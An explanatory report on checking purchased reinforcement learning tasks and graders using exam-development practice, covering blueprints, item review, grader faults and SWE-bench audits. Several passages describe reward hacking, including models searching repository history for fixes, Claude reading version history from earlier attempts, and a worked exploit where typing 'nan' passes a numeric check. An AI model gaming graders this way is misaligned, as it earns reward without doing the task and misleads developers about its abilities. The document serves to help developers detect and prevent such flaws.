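# Using exam-development practice to check purchased reinforcement learning tasks and graders

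## What developers buy, and how exam bodies build a question

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. AI developers first used RL on a large scale for maths and coding problems, whose answers a program can check, and have since extended it to office work, finance and medicine. Training this way takes a very large number of tasks. Developers write some in-house and buy others from vendors, who pay contractors to write them.

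Some of those tasks are faulty. The instructions may be ambiguous, the answer on file may be wrong, or the scoring program may accept an attempt that didn't do the work. Exam bodies have dealt with flawed questions and inconsistent markers for decades, and have developed a sequence of checks, from planning a test to analysing its results. How much of that sequence would work on a purchased RL task depends on the details of both fields.

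### How a model trains on a task

A task consists of a prompt, which states an objective, and a grader, which scores the model's attempt. The grader may be a set of software tests, a comparison with a stored answer, or a second language model that applies a rubric (an LLM judge). The model works in an environment, which is a software setting with files, tools and perhaps simulated applications. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this trade for the research group Epoch AI, describe two such applications. In a copy of Airbnb, the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. In a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, it must calculate five-year growth rates for a list of companies, and the grader compares its figures with the correct ones. One copied application can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one.

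During training, the model attempts the same task many times. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and the share of rollouts that the grader accepts is the task's pass rate. Algorithms such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) learn from the differences in score between rollouts on one task. Suppose a pass scores 1, a fail scores 0, and two of 64 rollouts pass. The average score is 2/64, or about 0.03, so the two passing rollouts are about 0.97 above average and the other 62 are about 0.03 below. The algorithm rescales these differences and uses them to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This makes the steps in the passing rollouts more likely and the steps in the others slightly less likely. If all 64 rollouts pass, or all 64 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

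On a hard task, then, the one or two rollouts that scored get a very large share of the credit, regardless of how they scored. If they scored by submitting an empty file that the grader accepts, training reinforces that behavior as strongly as it would have reinforced solving the problem.

### The trade in tasks

Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, count more than 35 new companies that sell environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and between one and three customers. Older suppliers such as Surge, Mercor, Turing and Handshake, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now compete with them. Software engineers build the environment. Contractors with knowledge of the field (finance professionals, doctors, lawyers) design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify how to score an attempt. One person can therefore write the question,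 the answer and the marking scheme, an arrangement that exam bodies take care to avoid.

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to the people Barber and Denain interviewed. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Environments are a separate expense. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack costs perhaps $300,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and a buyer who wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

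Mechanize, a vendor of software engineering tasks, estimates that a developer spends around $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on. This is one company's estimate, and Mechanize benefits if developers believe that quality is worth paying for. If the estimate is roughly right, a developer that buys a task for $200 spends twelve times that on computing, and spending another $200 to check the task would add less than a tenth to the total cost. Developers would then have reason to do more checking than the purchase price alone suggests.

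Several interviewees wanted tasks easy enough for the model to pass at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a true pass rate of 2 percent, the chance of at least one success is about 73 percent in 64 rollouts (1 − 0.98⁶⁴) and about 92 percent in 128, so a sound task near the lower limit will sometimes produce no successes. A task with no successes may be difficult or broken. One founder's remedy was a blind solve, in which another annotator attempts the task without having seen the answer. Some buyers will keep a few tasks at 0 percent because these can become learnable as the model improves. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches around 70 percent.

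The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model uses an exploit to earn the reward without doing what the task asks. A model might search the web for the solution, or look through a code repository's history for the later change that fixed the bug. One researcher's standard was that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". Graders rarely meet this standard on the first try, and one founder described many rounds of checking to get one that did.

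Their other main worry was quality control at scale. They said experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage. Contractors are paid per job or per hour, and some may secretly have a language model write the task, so someone has to catch it. Another complaint was that a vendor had hastily used AI to build copies of websites that were too buggy to use. Both worries come from people who build or buy tasks for a living and who spoke anonymously, so they are good evidence of which problems trouble people in the trade but weak evidence of how often tasks are faulty.

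Direct evidence on that is scarce. Kourabi and Patel report that most vendors keep their environments closed and supply them under exclusive contracts, with a few exceptions such as Prime Intellect, which publishes its own. Outsiders mostly have to infer what purchased tasks are like from public benchmarks and open training sets. That inference is reasonable for coding, where the formats are similar, but weaker for office work, where a contractor writes from scratch what a benchmark builder might have collected from real records.

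### One coding task in detail

The best-studied format comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of programming tasks drawn from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss it. A user reports a bug or asks for a feature by opening an "issue". A programmer then submits a change to the code, called a pull request, often with new tests that show the change works. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that altered the test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept a candidate only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

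The model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and a snapshot of the code from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It must produce a patch, or edit to the code, without seeing the programmer's own fix (the gold patch) or the tests that came with it. The gold patch changes 33 lines on average, so much of the difficulty is in finding the right place to edit. The grader applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests, all of which must pass. The fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the gold patch and passed after it, check whether the model's patch fixes the issue. The pass-to-pass tests, which should pass both before and after the gold patch, check whether the model's patch has broken anything else. A typical task has about 50 pass-to-pass tests.

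This procedure guarantees that the reference solution passes its own grader, but not that a different correct fix would pass or that a half-finished one would fail. Jimenez and colleagues consider it a strength that models may solve an issue differently from the original programmer, but that programmer wrote the tests to check one particular fix. Around 60 percent of the tasks have a single fail-to-pass test. Such a test may require a function name that the issue never mentions, or check only one of several cases that the issue describes. Expert audits of the benchmark later found both faults.

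Training sets use the same method, with more tasks and less human attention. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that starts from 450,000 pull requests, has a language model write the installation instructions, and ends with 21,336 tasks. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Ten minutes of expert time on each DeepSeek task would have added up to about 4,100 hours.

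### How an exam body makes a question

The exam profession calls a question and its scoring rule an item. Three associations of researchers and psychologists jointly publish the profession's main reference work in the United States, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), and have begun to revise it. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the revision committee. *A Checklist Evaluating Credentialing Testing Programs* (Cizek, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) sets out the six steps of test development in the *Standards*. A developer decides what the scores will mean and how they will be used, specifies the content and format, specifies how to run and score the test, writes the items, screens them, and finally sets up scoring and evaluates the whole test. Exam bodies divide the work up differently but follow much the same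 order.

Exam developers specify what a test should measure before they write any questions. For a licensing exam, they usually begin with a job analysis, a study of what people in the occupation do and what they need to know to do it safely. They use this to write a blueprint. ETS (2014), the American testing company, requires the blueprint to cover the skills the test should measure, the item formats, the timing, the review procedures and the statistics that a good item should show. One purpose is to keep out construct-irrelevant variance, which means differences in scores caused by something other than the skill being tested, such as reading speed in an arithmetic test.

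Next, subject experts write the questions. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME, 2026), which scores the US licensing exam for doctors, draws on more than 400 physicians, medical school teachers and other health professionals. Each writes an assigned set of questions in their own specialty. They may not know how to write exam questions, so NBME staff train them and edit their drafts.

A committee then reviews every item. NBME's *Journey of an Item* (2026) describes a meeting at which the members approve each question as a group, and a question may go through several rounds. ETS has its reviewers assess each item's content accuracy, match with the specification, clarity of directions, likely difficulty and completeness of the scoring rubric. It also asks for a record of the reviewers and their qualifications, and for some reviewers from outside ETS where appropriate.

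Before an approved question counts toward a score, NBME pretests it by placing it, unscored, in live exams. Analysts then study how candidates answer it. They look at its difficulty, expressed as p, the proportion of candidates who answer correctly, and its discrimination, or how strongly success on the item goes with success on the others. An item that weak candidates get right more often than strong ones has something wrong with it. If an exam body cannot run a pretest, ETS accepts a small pilot or an analysis after the exam but before anyone receives a score. ETS also advises a new pretest when writers have substantially revised an item.

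Key validation means confirming that the listed answer, the key, is the only right one. The American Board of Ophthalmology does this every year for questions that doctors have already answered (ABO, 2019). Its experts review how each question performed and look for debatable answers, typing errors and mistakes in the context. If they judge a question unfair, they remove it from scoring and give everyone credit. The board does this because some questions still don't work as expected, even though all of them pass a quality check before publication.

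Exam bodies also check the marking. Where people judge the answers, ETS trains them on sample responses at each score level, then mixes answers already scored by experts into their normal work to detect markers whose standards drift. Where a machine scores complex answers, human raters check every answer if the stakes are high and the machine's reliability is unproven, and a sample otherwise. The medical licensing programme runs two independent scoring systems in parallel, and USMLE (2026) reports that no candidate's request for a recheck has ever changed a score. This record covers only the calculation of scores, because a recheck does not review the questions or the answers. Two systems with the same wrong answer key would agree, as would two runs of the same faulty software test.

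Monitoring continues for as long as a question is in use. NBME tracks changes in how questions perform, and its experts regularly reread them to check whether medical practice has changed. NBME eventually retires each question. The licensing programme also analyses candidates' responses for unusual patterns, and can cancel a result if it has good reason to doubt that the score reflects what the candidate knows.

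Going through all these stages does not prove that the result is good. Cizek and colleagues warn that a testing programme can satisfy every element of their checklist and still fall short of acceptable practice. For instance, it might report its reliability figures as required, but the figures might be terrible. Similarly, a vendor's claim that two experts reviewed each task does not prove that the tasks are good.

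### What can be wrong with a task

The growth-rate task in the Bloomberg copy can go wrong in several ways. For example, the contractor might take one company's revenue from the wrong year. The reference answer would then be wrong, so the grader would reject every correct attempt (a false reject) and accept any attempt that repeats the contractor's mistake (a false pass). Exam bodies know this defect well and use key validation to find it.

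Suppose instead that the figures are right, but a file containing them sits in a folder the model can open. Or suppose the grader accepts any output with the right number anywhere in it, so that a long list of guesses will pass. Either flaw makes this a hackable task, meaning one whose grader accepts at least one known exploit. The reference answer is correct and an honest attempt gets the score it deserves, so a reviewer who reads the prompt and works through the sums will find nothing wrong.

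Suppose the prompt asks for a written comparison of the companies, scored by an LLM judge. If the judge gives extra marks for length or a confident tone, the grader is biased. Random marking errors tend to cancel out over many rollouts, but a bias shifts scores in the same direction every time, so training will reinforce length or confidence as readily as anything else that raises the score. Human markers have biases too, which is why exam bodies compare their marks with those of experts.

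Ambiguous prompts produce false rejects even when the reference answer is defensible. If a prompt does not say whether to use calendar years or financial years, a model that chooses the reading the task writer did not intend fails despite doing everything right. The writer will find the ambiguity hard to notice because they know which reading they meant, and so will any reviewer who has already seen the answer.

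These faults show up differently. If a reference answer is wrong, strong models may fail where they should succeed. A hackable task can have a normal pass rate. Bias in a judge may go unnoticed until someone marks the same answers independently.

### Where the comparison with exams breaks down

An exam measures a person, usually once, and changes them little. USMLE forbids candidates to take the exam for practice, or for any reason other than to pass. RL training is almost entirely practice. A model may attempt one task 64 or 128 times in a single round, and each round changes the model. Vendors' customers want tasks mainly for training. An employee of one startup told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one.

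This affects how much harm a defect does. A candidate typically needs to get about 60 percent of the questions right to pass a licensing exam, so one bad question among many changes the total only a little, and the exam body can drop it and recalculate. Dropping a bad task from training prevents further harm but does not undo any weight update it has already contributed to. What a model learns from a faulty task may also carry over to sound tasks.

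The statistics also need to be read differently. A useful exam item separates strong candidates from weak ones, whereas a useful RL task separates good attempts from bad ones by the same model. Pretest results for an exam item also stay relevant for a good while, because next year's candidates resemble this year's. The pass rate of an RL task is supposed to change as the model improves, and a developer's check on an earlier model may be a poor guide to how a more capable one will behave. The *Standards* allow for this problem in principle. As Cizek and colleagues explain, validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of the scores, not to the test itself, so evidence that a set of tasks measures models well does not show that it will train them well.

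For a buyer of RL tasks, the largest gap in exam practice is in protecting the grader from attack. Candidates do cheat, and ETS lists impersonation, leaked questions, unauthorised help and even breaking into the computers that hold the answer keys. But few candidates have the skill or opportunity for a break-in, and those caught cheating face cancelled scores, a permanent record and a possible ban. A model in training faces no such deterrent unless the developer builds one in. It also doesn't have to intend to cheat, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scored, and over thousands of rollouts some will stumble on a weakness in the grader if one is within reach. It has more opportunity, too, than a candidate marking a sheet, because its answer to a coding task is a program, which often runs on the same machine as the tests that grade it. Exam security concentrates on guarding the questions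 and identifying the candidates, so it offers little guidance on whether a grader can withstand the answers it has to run.

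## Writing the specification and briefing the task writers

Before an exam body asks anyone to write a question, it decides what the exam covers, how much of it each subject gets and what a good question on each subject looks like. A contractor who receives only a topic and a deadline has to decide all of this alone, and will probably choose whatever makes the task quickest to write.

### Blueprints and item specifications

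ASC's *Item Writing Guide* (2025) advises test developers to document each link in the chain from the job analysis to the specifications, the items, the scores and their interpretation. The blueprint divides the exam among topics, and NBME's *Item-Writing Guide* (2021) tells examiners to decide each topic's importance in advance and give it testing time in proportion. A test of general medical practice with only heart questions would be a poor guide to general competence, even if every question were sound.

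An item specification describes a family of similar questions. *An introduction to the use of evidence-centered design in test development* (Zieky, 2014) lists the usual contents: the skill, the materials a candidate might receive, what the candidate must do, which elements are required and which can vary, what makes one version harder than another, and several sample questions.

A buyer of RL tasks can use a blueprint to set quotas for each kind of task in a batch, so that the vendor doesn't fill it with whichever kind is cheapest to produce. Quotas also help balance tasks that call for a behavior with tasks that don't. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of web search. If every test rewards searching, developers may end up with a model that searches for almost everything, so Anthropic also wrote tests in which the model should answer from what it already knows.

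### Asking what a pass would prove

Writers often don't explain why a good answer would be evidence of the skill. Researchers at ETS developed evidence-centred design in the 1990s to make that reasoning explicit. *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design* (Mislevy and Riconscente, 2005) takes the method's three questions from the psychologist Samuel Messick: what knowledge or skill does the examiner want to assess, what behaviour would reveal it, and what situation would produce that behaviour? The examiner designs the task only after answering these questions.

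Zieky writes the resulting argument as "if X, then Y, because Z". If an aspiring firefighter drags a 200-pound dummy 45 feet through a smoke-filled hallway in the time allowed (X), they have some of the strength and speed the job needs (Y), because the exercise reproduces important physical parts of the job (Z). The designer then looks for other explanations of the result, such as difficult English in a question meant to test maths.

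Other explanations for a result matter just as much for RL tasks. A task may produce false rejects if an attempt can fail for a reason unrelated to the objective, and false passes if an attempt can pass without meeting it. Exam designers write mostly about capable candidates who fail, so a buyer who uses their method has to put more work into false passes.

Researchers have already adapted the method to AI. *ECBD* (2024) applies it to the design of language benchmarks, and *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) applies it to the prompts that examiners give a model. An exam supports a claim about a person, and NBME says a reproducible score typically needs 100 or more multiple-choice questions, so any single question can be weak evidence. But an RL training algorithm acts on the score of every attempt, so each task must by itself support the claim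 that an attempt with a high score did what the prompt asked.

When ETS introduced the method, experienced test developers complained about the vocabulary and about documenting things "everybody knows", and Zieky recalls that they took several years to become comfortable with it. Zieky considers it least useful for writing more questions like the existing ones and most useful for measuring something new. By that reasoning, a buyer could write one careful specification for bug-fixing tasks and reuse it many times, but should write a new one for a first batch of accounting tasks. Zieky argues from experience at ETS and does not report a measured fall in the number of faulty questions.

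### Rules against ambiguity and irrelevant difficulty

NBME separates irrelevant difficulty, which makes a question hard for the wrong reason, from cues that help a test-wise candidate guess. One of its examples of irrelevant difficulty asks candidates to rank five families by the risk that a second child will have Down syndrome. The families are numbered in Roman numerals and each answer option is a sequence such as "III, IV, I, V, II", so candidates have to sort numerals as well as know genetics. NBME's revision asks which family has the greatest risk. Vague words are another common fault. Even experts disagree about how often "usually" means, so a question that relies on the word can have several right answers.

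NBME advises writers to check a question by covering the answer options and trying to answer it. The equivalent for an RL task is to hide the grader and the reference solution, then ask a competent person to describe an output that would pass. If they can't, the prompt is missing something.

*A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) lists 31 rules drawn from 27 textbooks and 27 studies and reviews. Fourteen of the rules concern answer options, which most RL tasks lack. Several of the others apply directly to RL tasks, such as giving very clear directions, cutting excess words, and avoiding trick questions and matters of opinion.

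These rules are easier to state than to follow. In *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning*, Haladyna (2022) gives the sample question "In Turkey, which river is the longest?", with the Kızılırmak as the answer. Haladyna concedes that this might be a trick question, because the other options, the Euphrates and the Tigris, are very long rivers that Turkey shares with other countries. A candidate has to guess whether the question means a river's whole length or only the part inside Turkey.

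For AI tasks, Anthropic's main rule is that "everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description". An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, showed that a model can fail through no fault of its own when a prompt asks for a script without saying where to save it and the tests check only one location. Anthropic also describes tasks by the AI evaluator METR that told models to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. This kind of mismatch makes a benchmark's results misleading, and in training it would reward a model for disregarding instructions.

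Faults of this kind can have a large effect on scores. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench. The grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…, some instructions were ambiguous, and some results could not be reproduced exactly. The score rose to 95 percent after Anthropic fixed the faults and gave the model less restrictive software to work through. Because both changed at once, the rise overstates the effect of the faults alone.

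A writer could overreact by dictating every step. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026), which draws on more than a year of reviewing Terminal-Bench tasks, lists over-prescriptive specifications and merely clerical difficulty among the common failures. A prompt can follow both pieces of advice by describing the result in full and leaving the method open. If the grader checks the method, the writer will feel pressure to prescribe it, so it is usually better to drop that check.

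### What flawed questions did to exam results

Downing (2005), in *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students*, studied four exams that medical school teachers had written for their own students. Three judges, who had not seen the results, checked 219 questions against the 31 rules and found 100 questions flawed. The most common flaws were unclear focus and negative phrasing ("Which of the following will NOT occur…"). Downing then scored the flawed and sound questions separately. Of 749 results, 86 percent were passes when only the sound questions counted, and 77 percent when only the flawed ones did. In 102 cases a student passed on the sound questions but failed on the flawed ones, and in 30 cases the reverse happened.

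Downing concluded that flawed questions may have wrongly failed as many as 10 to 15 percent of students. That looks too high, because nobody's result depended on the flawed questions alone. On the full exams, 637 students passed, compared with 646 when only the sound questions were scored, a net difference of nine. One exam accounts for 62 of the 72 extra failures on flawed questions. Downing also did not test corrected versions of the same questions, so some of the extra failures may have occurred because the flawed questions covered harder material.

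*The impact of item-writing flaws in multiple-choice questions on student achievement* (Tarrant and Ware, 2008) found a different pattern in ten nursing exams in Hong Kong, where 47.3 percent of questions were flawed. With the flawed questions removed, the share of students who passed fell from 94.3 to 90.6 percent, but the share who scored at least 80 percent rose from 14.5 to 20.9 percent. The flaws seem to have helped some weak students and held back some strong ones, perhaps because some flaws gave away answers while others confused students who knew the subject.

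For RL, a flaw that favours weak attempts over strong ones is the more damaging kind, because it would train the model in the wrong direction. It may also be hard to detect with the usual statistics. Downing found little relation between flaws and reliability (the consistency of scores across a test), because reliability reflects random error and these flaws shift scores systematically.

### Who writes the tasks

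The teachers in these studies were probably more like task contractors than national licensing exam writers. They knew their subject, but few nurse educators are formally trained to write questions, according to *The frequency of item writing flaws in multiple-choice questions* (Tarrant, Knierim and colleagues, 2006). NBME has run workshops for thousands of writers, including teachers who wanted to write questions for their own exams. In its fairness guidelines, ETS (2022) wants everyone who develops its materials to be trained, because leaving problems for reviewers to find causes avoidable rework.

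Contractors need somewhat different skills. The founders and researchers whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted people who know the field, prompt well and have a sense of how people use AI tools. Some thought a heavy user of current models could be better than an AI researcher at judging what is hard for those models. Figures on what exam bodies pay their writers are scarce, and the contractor's share can't be worked out from the prices that developers pay vendors for tasks.

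Figures on how many draft questions pass review are almost as rare. PSI's *Test Development* reports a pilot in which 65.6 percent of AI-generated questions were approved for pretesting. PSI sells this service and doesn't say how many questions were in the pilot, and the rate for human writers may be quite different. Still, a vendor who accepts nearly every draft should have to explain why its acceptance rate is so much higher.

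Paying contractors per accepted task gives them a reason to do only what the acceptance checks require. They earn nothing extra for spending an hour removing an ambiguity that no reviewer would notice. Language models strengthen this incentive because contractors can use them to produce a plausible draft with almost no effort. If one model writes the prompt, the reference solution and the tests, all three may contain the same misunderstanding, and the solution will pass its own tests. Bercovich lists AI-generated instructions among the common failures. PSI uses AI openly, with subject experts in control and content drawn from approved sources. A buyer could similarly require contractors to disclose which parts a model drafted and to write the specification themselves.

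One vendor, Abundant AI, has made its brief public. *Task Criteria* tells writers to choose realistic work, include all the information needed, and write tests that reject cheating but accept an unexpected valid solution. It also requires two automatic checks. The first confirms that the tests fail when nothing has been changed, which catches a grader that accepts an empty attempt. The second confirms that the tests pass with the reference solution, which catches a reference solution that doesn't work. The writer has to judge whether the tests grade other attempts correctly.

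Two parts of the brief are questionable. Abundant AI suggests making tasks difficult with rare programming languages or edits to many files, which may not involve the skill a buyer wants to train. It also suggests giving the results of a failed check to a coding model so that it can fix the task. A model that only has to make the reference solution pass could do so by weakening the tests.

### A loose task and its specification

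Suppose a contractor submits a workbook of orders with the prompt "Tidy up the orders and summarise revenue by region for the first quarter." The grader compares four cells with stored totals.

The workbook shows $50,000 of orders for the North region, including $2,000 that was later refunded and another $1,500 from duplicate rows. An analyst might reasonably report $50,000, $48,000, $48,500 or $46,500, depending on whether they subtract the refunds and the duplicates. The grader accepts only $46,500. It also requires the total to be in a particular cell, which isn't specified in the prompt.

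The specification starts with the claim that a passing attempt has turned messy order records into a correct summary that will stay correct when the records change. The evidence is that the totals match the reference before and after the data is edited. The situation has to include duplicates, refunds and misspelled region names, because the skill being tested is handling these, not guessing the output cell.

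The revised prompt reads: "Add a sheet called Summary showing each region's revenue, after refunds, for orders dated January to March 2026. Count each order number once. List the four region names from the Regions sheet in column A and their totals in column B. The totals must update when someone edits the Orders sheet. Leave the Orders sheet's contents unchanged."

| Requirement in the prompt | What the grader checks | Must be accepted | Must fail |
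|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue after refunds, January to March 2026, each order counted once | Each total is within one cent of the reference | Any currency format, including text such as "$46,500" | Totals that include refunds or duplicates |
| Region names from the Regions sheet | Each of the four names has a total | Regions in any order | "North" and "North" as separate regions |
| Names in column A and totals in column B of Summary | The grader finds one total beside each name | A title, a header row or extra columns | Several guesses for one region |
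| Totals update when Orders changes | The grader edits a copy, recalculates and compares again | Any working formula, or a pivot table that the grader refreshes | Correct totals typed in by hand |
| Contents of Orders unchanged | The cell contents match the original | Wider columns | Duplicates deleted from Orders |

Each row links a check to a requirement. If the grader also checked for two decimal places, that check would have no row, and the writer would have to mention it in the prompt or remove it. A requirement without a check would be just as easy to spot. The writer also has to make sure that duplicate rows are identical, because otherwise nobody would know which one to count. The last two columns can serve as test cases. The contractor supplies a workbook for each entry, and the buyer runs the grader on every workbook.

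### Exploits that nobody listed

A grader can satisfy this whole table and still be hackable. Because it accepts totals stored as text, it has to convert them to numbers. Suppose its programmer wrote Python code that fails a total if it differs from the reference by more than one cent. A model could then type "nan" beside every region and pass. Python converts that text into a special value meaning "not a number", and checking whether this value is greater than any number returns false. The same thing happens after the grader edits the data, so the model passes every check without calculating anything. The weakness comes from accepting totals stored as text, which the specification was right to require.

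Real models also find routes that task designers did not expect. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts. Lists of acceptable answers can also be incomplete. In a flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure. A writer can add each case to the specification once somebody has found it, but finding new cases requires trying to break the grader.

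## Having experts review each task before any model tries it

After a contractor submits a task, the buyer can ask other experts in the subject to review it. Exam boards depend on such reviews, and few of their papers reach candidates with a known error. OpenAI has organised three expert reviews of public coding tasks since 2024, and the later ones found many faults in tasks that earlier reviewers had approved. Most purchased tasks are private, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers catch faults more reliably in those.

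### How exam boards review a paper

Suto and Ireland (2021), in *Principles for Minimizing Errors in Examination Papers and Other Educational Assessment Instruments*, describe how large exam organisations usually prepare papers. Writers draft the questions, then colleagues check, edit and recheck them, often several times, while assembling them into a paper. Some boards also pretest the questions, or have an adult "work" the paper as a candidate would. Senior staff make the last checks before printing.

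*What do we mean by question paper error?* (Rushton, Vitello and Suto, 2021) lists six qualities that reviewers judge: accuracy, clarity, consistency, alignment with the specification, offensiveness, and equal difficulty for different groups of candidates. Roughly speaking, content reviewers check accuracy and alignment, editors check clarity and consistency, and fairness reviewers check the other two. A buyer of RL tasks needs the content and editorial checks but little of the fairness review, since the only candidate is a model.

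When Rushton and colleagues interviewed 36 people who produce exams at Cambridge, they found no agreed definition of an error. One manager would use the word only for a problem that reaches a candidate's desk, while others counted almost any spelling mistake. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, sorts errors by their effect: those that make a meaningful answer impossible, those that cause unintended difficulty, and those that make no difference. All three categories concern candidates who can't show what they know, so none covers a question that gives marks to candidates who don't know the subject, the exam equivalent of a false pass. ACER's *Quality determination of assessment items*, written for medical educators, recommends that a question be "a sort of little diagnostic test". This standard suits RL tasks better because a diagnostic test can give false positives as well as false negatives.

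### Errors that survive the checks

Rushton and colleagues report 56 errors in 6,304 English question papers in 2019, or fewer than one per hundred papers. This counts only the errors that somebody noticed. OCR, one of the English exam boards, recorded errors in 0.6 percent of its materials in 2016 and 3.8 percent in 2017, according to Ofqual's *Notice of Intention to Impose a Monetary Penalty* (2018). OCR added new ways of finding errors in 2017 and expected the count to rise. A vendor may therefore report very few defects because its writers are careful or because its reviewers are careless.

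One of those 2017 errors was in an English literature paper for 16-year-olds. The first draft asked how "the conflict" influences the outcome of *Romeo and Juliet*. A colleague who checked the draft found this ambiguous, then found the revised version too broad, and suggested asking about Tybalt's hatred of the Capulets. But Tybalt is a Capulet, and he hates the Montagues. The question's author did not object, and OCR created the mark scheme at the same time, with the same mistake. Every later check missed it, including one by a person who sat the final proof as a candidate would. That person reportedly said afterwards that their version hadn't mentioned Capulets, and their notes did not make clear which name they had read. OCR learned of the mistake when a school telephoned during the exam.

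OCR concluded that experienced people had read what they expected to see, and argued that a fine would not prevent human error. Ofqual disagreed, because exam boards are responsible for designing systems that remove the consequences of human error as far as possible. It found the exam paper unfit for purpose and proposed a fine of £175,000. OCR had to pay the fine and costs, as Tes reported in *OCR forced to pay £187K for GCSE exam blunder* (2018). By OCR's count, the error directly affected 5,703 candidates.

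Someone introduced the mistake into the paper while fixing a different problem, so a buyer should send a corrected task through the whole review again. The mark scheme didn't expose the mistake because the same people wrote it at the same time. A contractor who writes the prompt, the reference solution and the tests in one sitting can easily make the same mistake in all three.

OCR had more trouble in 2025, when its physics papers and mark schemes contained 12 errors. Staff identified five before the exams, five after them and two only after candidates had their results. Ofqual's *Notice of monetary penalty in respect of Cambridge OCR* (2026) attributes the errors to inadequate controls and a workforce that was too small and not competent enough, and imposes a £270,000 fine. Another board, AQA, made its mark scheme for a 2018 French question too prescriptive, and later gave 527 students the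 extra marks they deserved. Software tests that accept only one fix are too prescriptive in the same way.

Some errors occur in scoring rather than in the questions. *More Errors Are Seen In the Scoring of Tests, Boston Researchers Say* (Galley, 2003) describes a study of American testing companies by Kathleen Rhoades and George Madaus, who counted one reported error in 1976 and 14 in 1999. A publisher replied that more tests will produce more errors, and Rhoades added that people now examine scores more closely, so the rise doesn't prove that the companies had become careless. A case from 1999 is more informative than the trend. A programming error at CTB/McGraw-Hill gave about 250,000 students in six states incorrect scores. A statistician in Tennessee noticed that two-thirds of the state's scores had fallen and asked the company to investigate.

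Automated marking still goes wrong in this way. An English language test used for university admissions gave incorrect results nearly 100,000 times between August 2023 and September 2025, as Times Higher Education reported in *IELTS test provider fined £875,000 over marking failures* (2026). Reviewers could have read every question on either test without finding the fault, because it was in the marking software.

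Exam boards often respond to an error by adding another check. Suto and Ireland argue that this can backfire, because each checker feels less responsible when others will also look, and the extra work makes deadlines harder to meet. In a proofreading experiment they describe, people who could earn more money for a good score worked faster and found more of the easy errors, while those who stood to lose money found more of the difficult ones. A buyer who pays reviewers a bonus for each fault they report may therefore receive many reports of typing errors and few of subtle mismatches between a prompt and its tests.

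They draw most of their argument from aviation, medicine and other industries, because there is little research on errors in exam papers. They suggest using past papers in controlled trials to compare checks, but note that this would be expensive for such rare errors. A buyer of RL tasks could run a cheaper version by slipping some tasks with known faults into each batch and counting how many the reviewers flag.

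### OpenAI's screening of SWE-bench

By 2024 OpenAI suspected that many SWE-bench tasks were hard or impossible to pass for reasons unrelated to a model's skill. It recruited 93 developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Before starting, the developers had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's own engineers had carefully labelled.

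Three developers separately scored each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its issue description was and how unfair its fail-to-pass tests were to valid fixes. A task was removed if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either measure or reported another major problem.

In one of the faulty tasks, a user complained that a software library ignored a setting called "copy". The tests required the fix to display a warning with the exact wording that the original programmers had chosen in a later discussion. The task did not include that discussion, so the model had almost no chance of passing.

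The developers flagged 38.3 percent of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1 percent for unfair tests. Many had both faults, and OpenAI removed 68.3 percent in total. It selected 500 of the remaining tasks, favoring the hardest, and published them as SWE-bench Verified. The best score for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, rose from 16 percent on the original benchmark to 33.2 percent on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

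The developers did not score whether a test was too easy to satisfy, and could report this only in a free-text box for other problems. The 68.3 percent therefore indicates how often the graders might reject good work, but gives very little information about how often they accepted bad work.

### What the developers missed

Eighteen months later, OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which describes a second review. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent).

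In 49 of these, the tests required details of the code that a correct fix didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool display Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A model that solved the problem with a differently named function failed before the tests had checked anything. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One of these tasks came from a code change that fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three even though the description mentioned only one. The other seven tasks had various problems.

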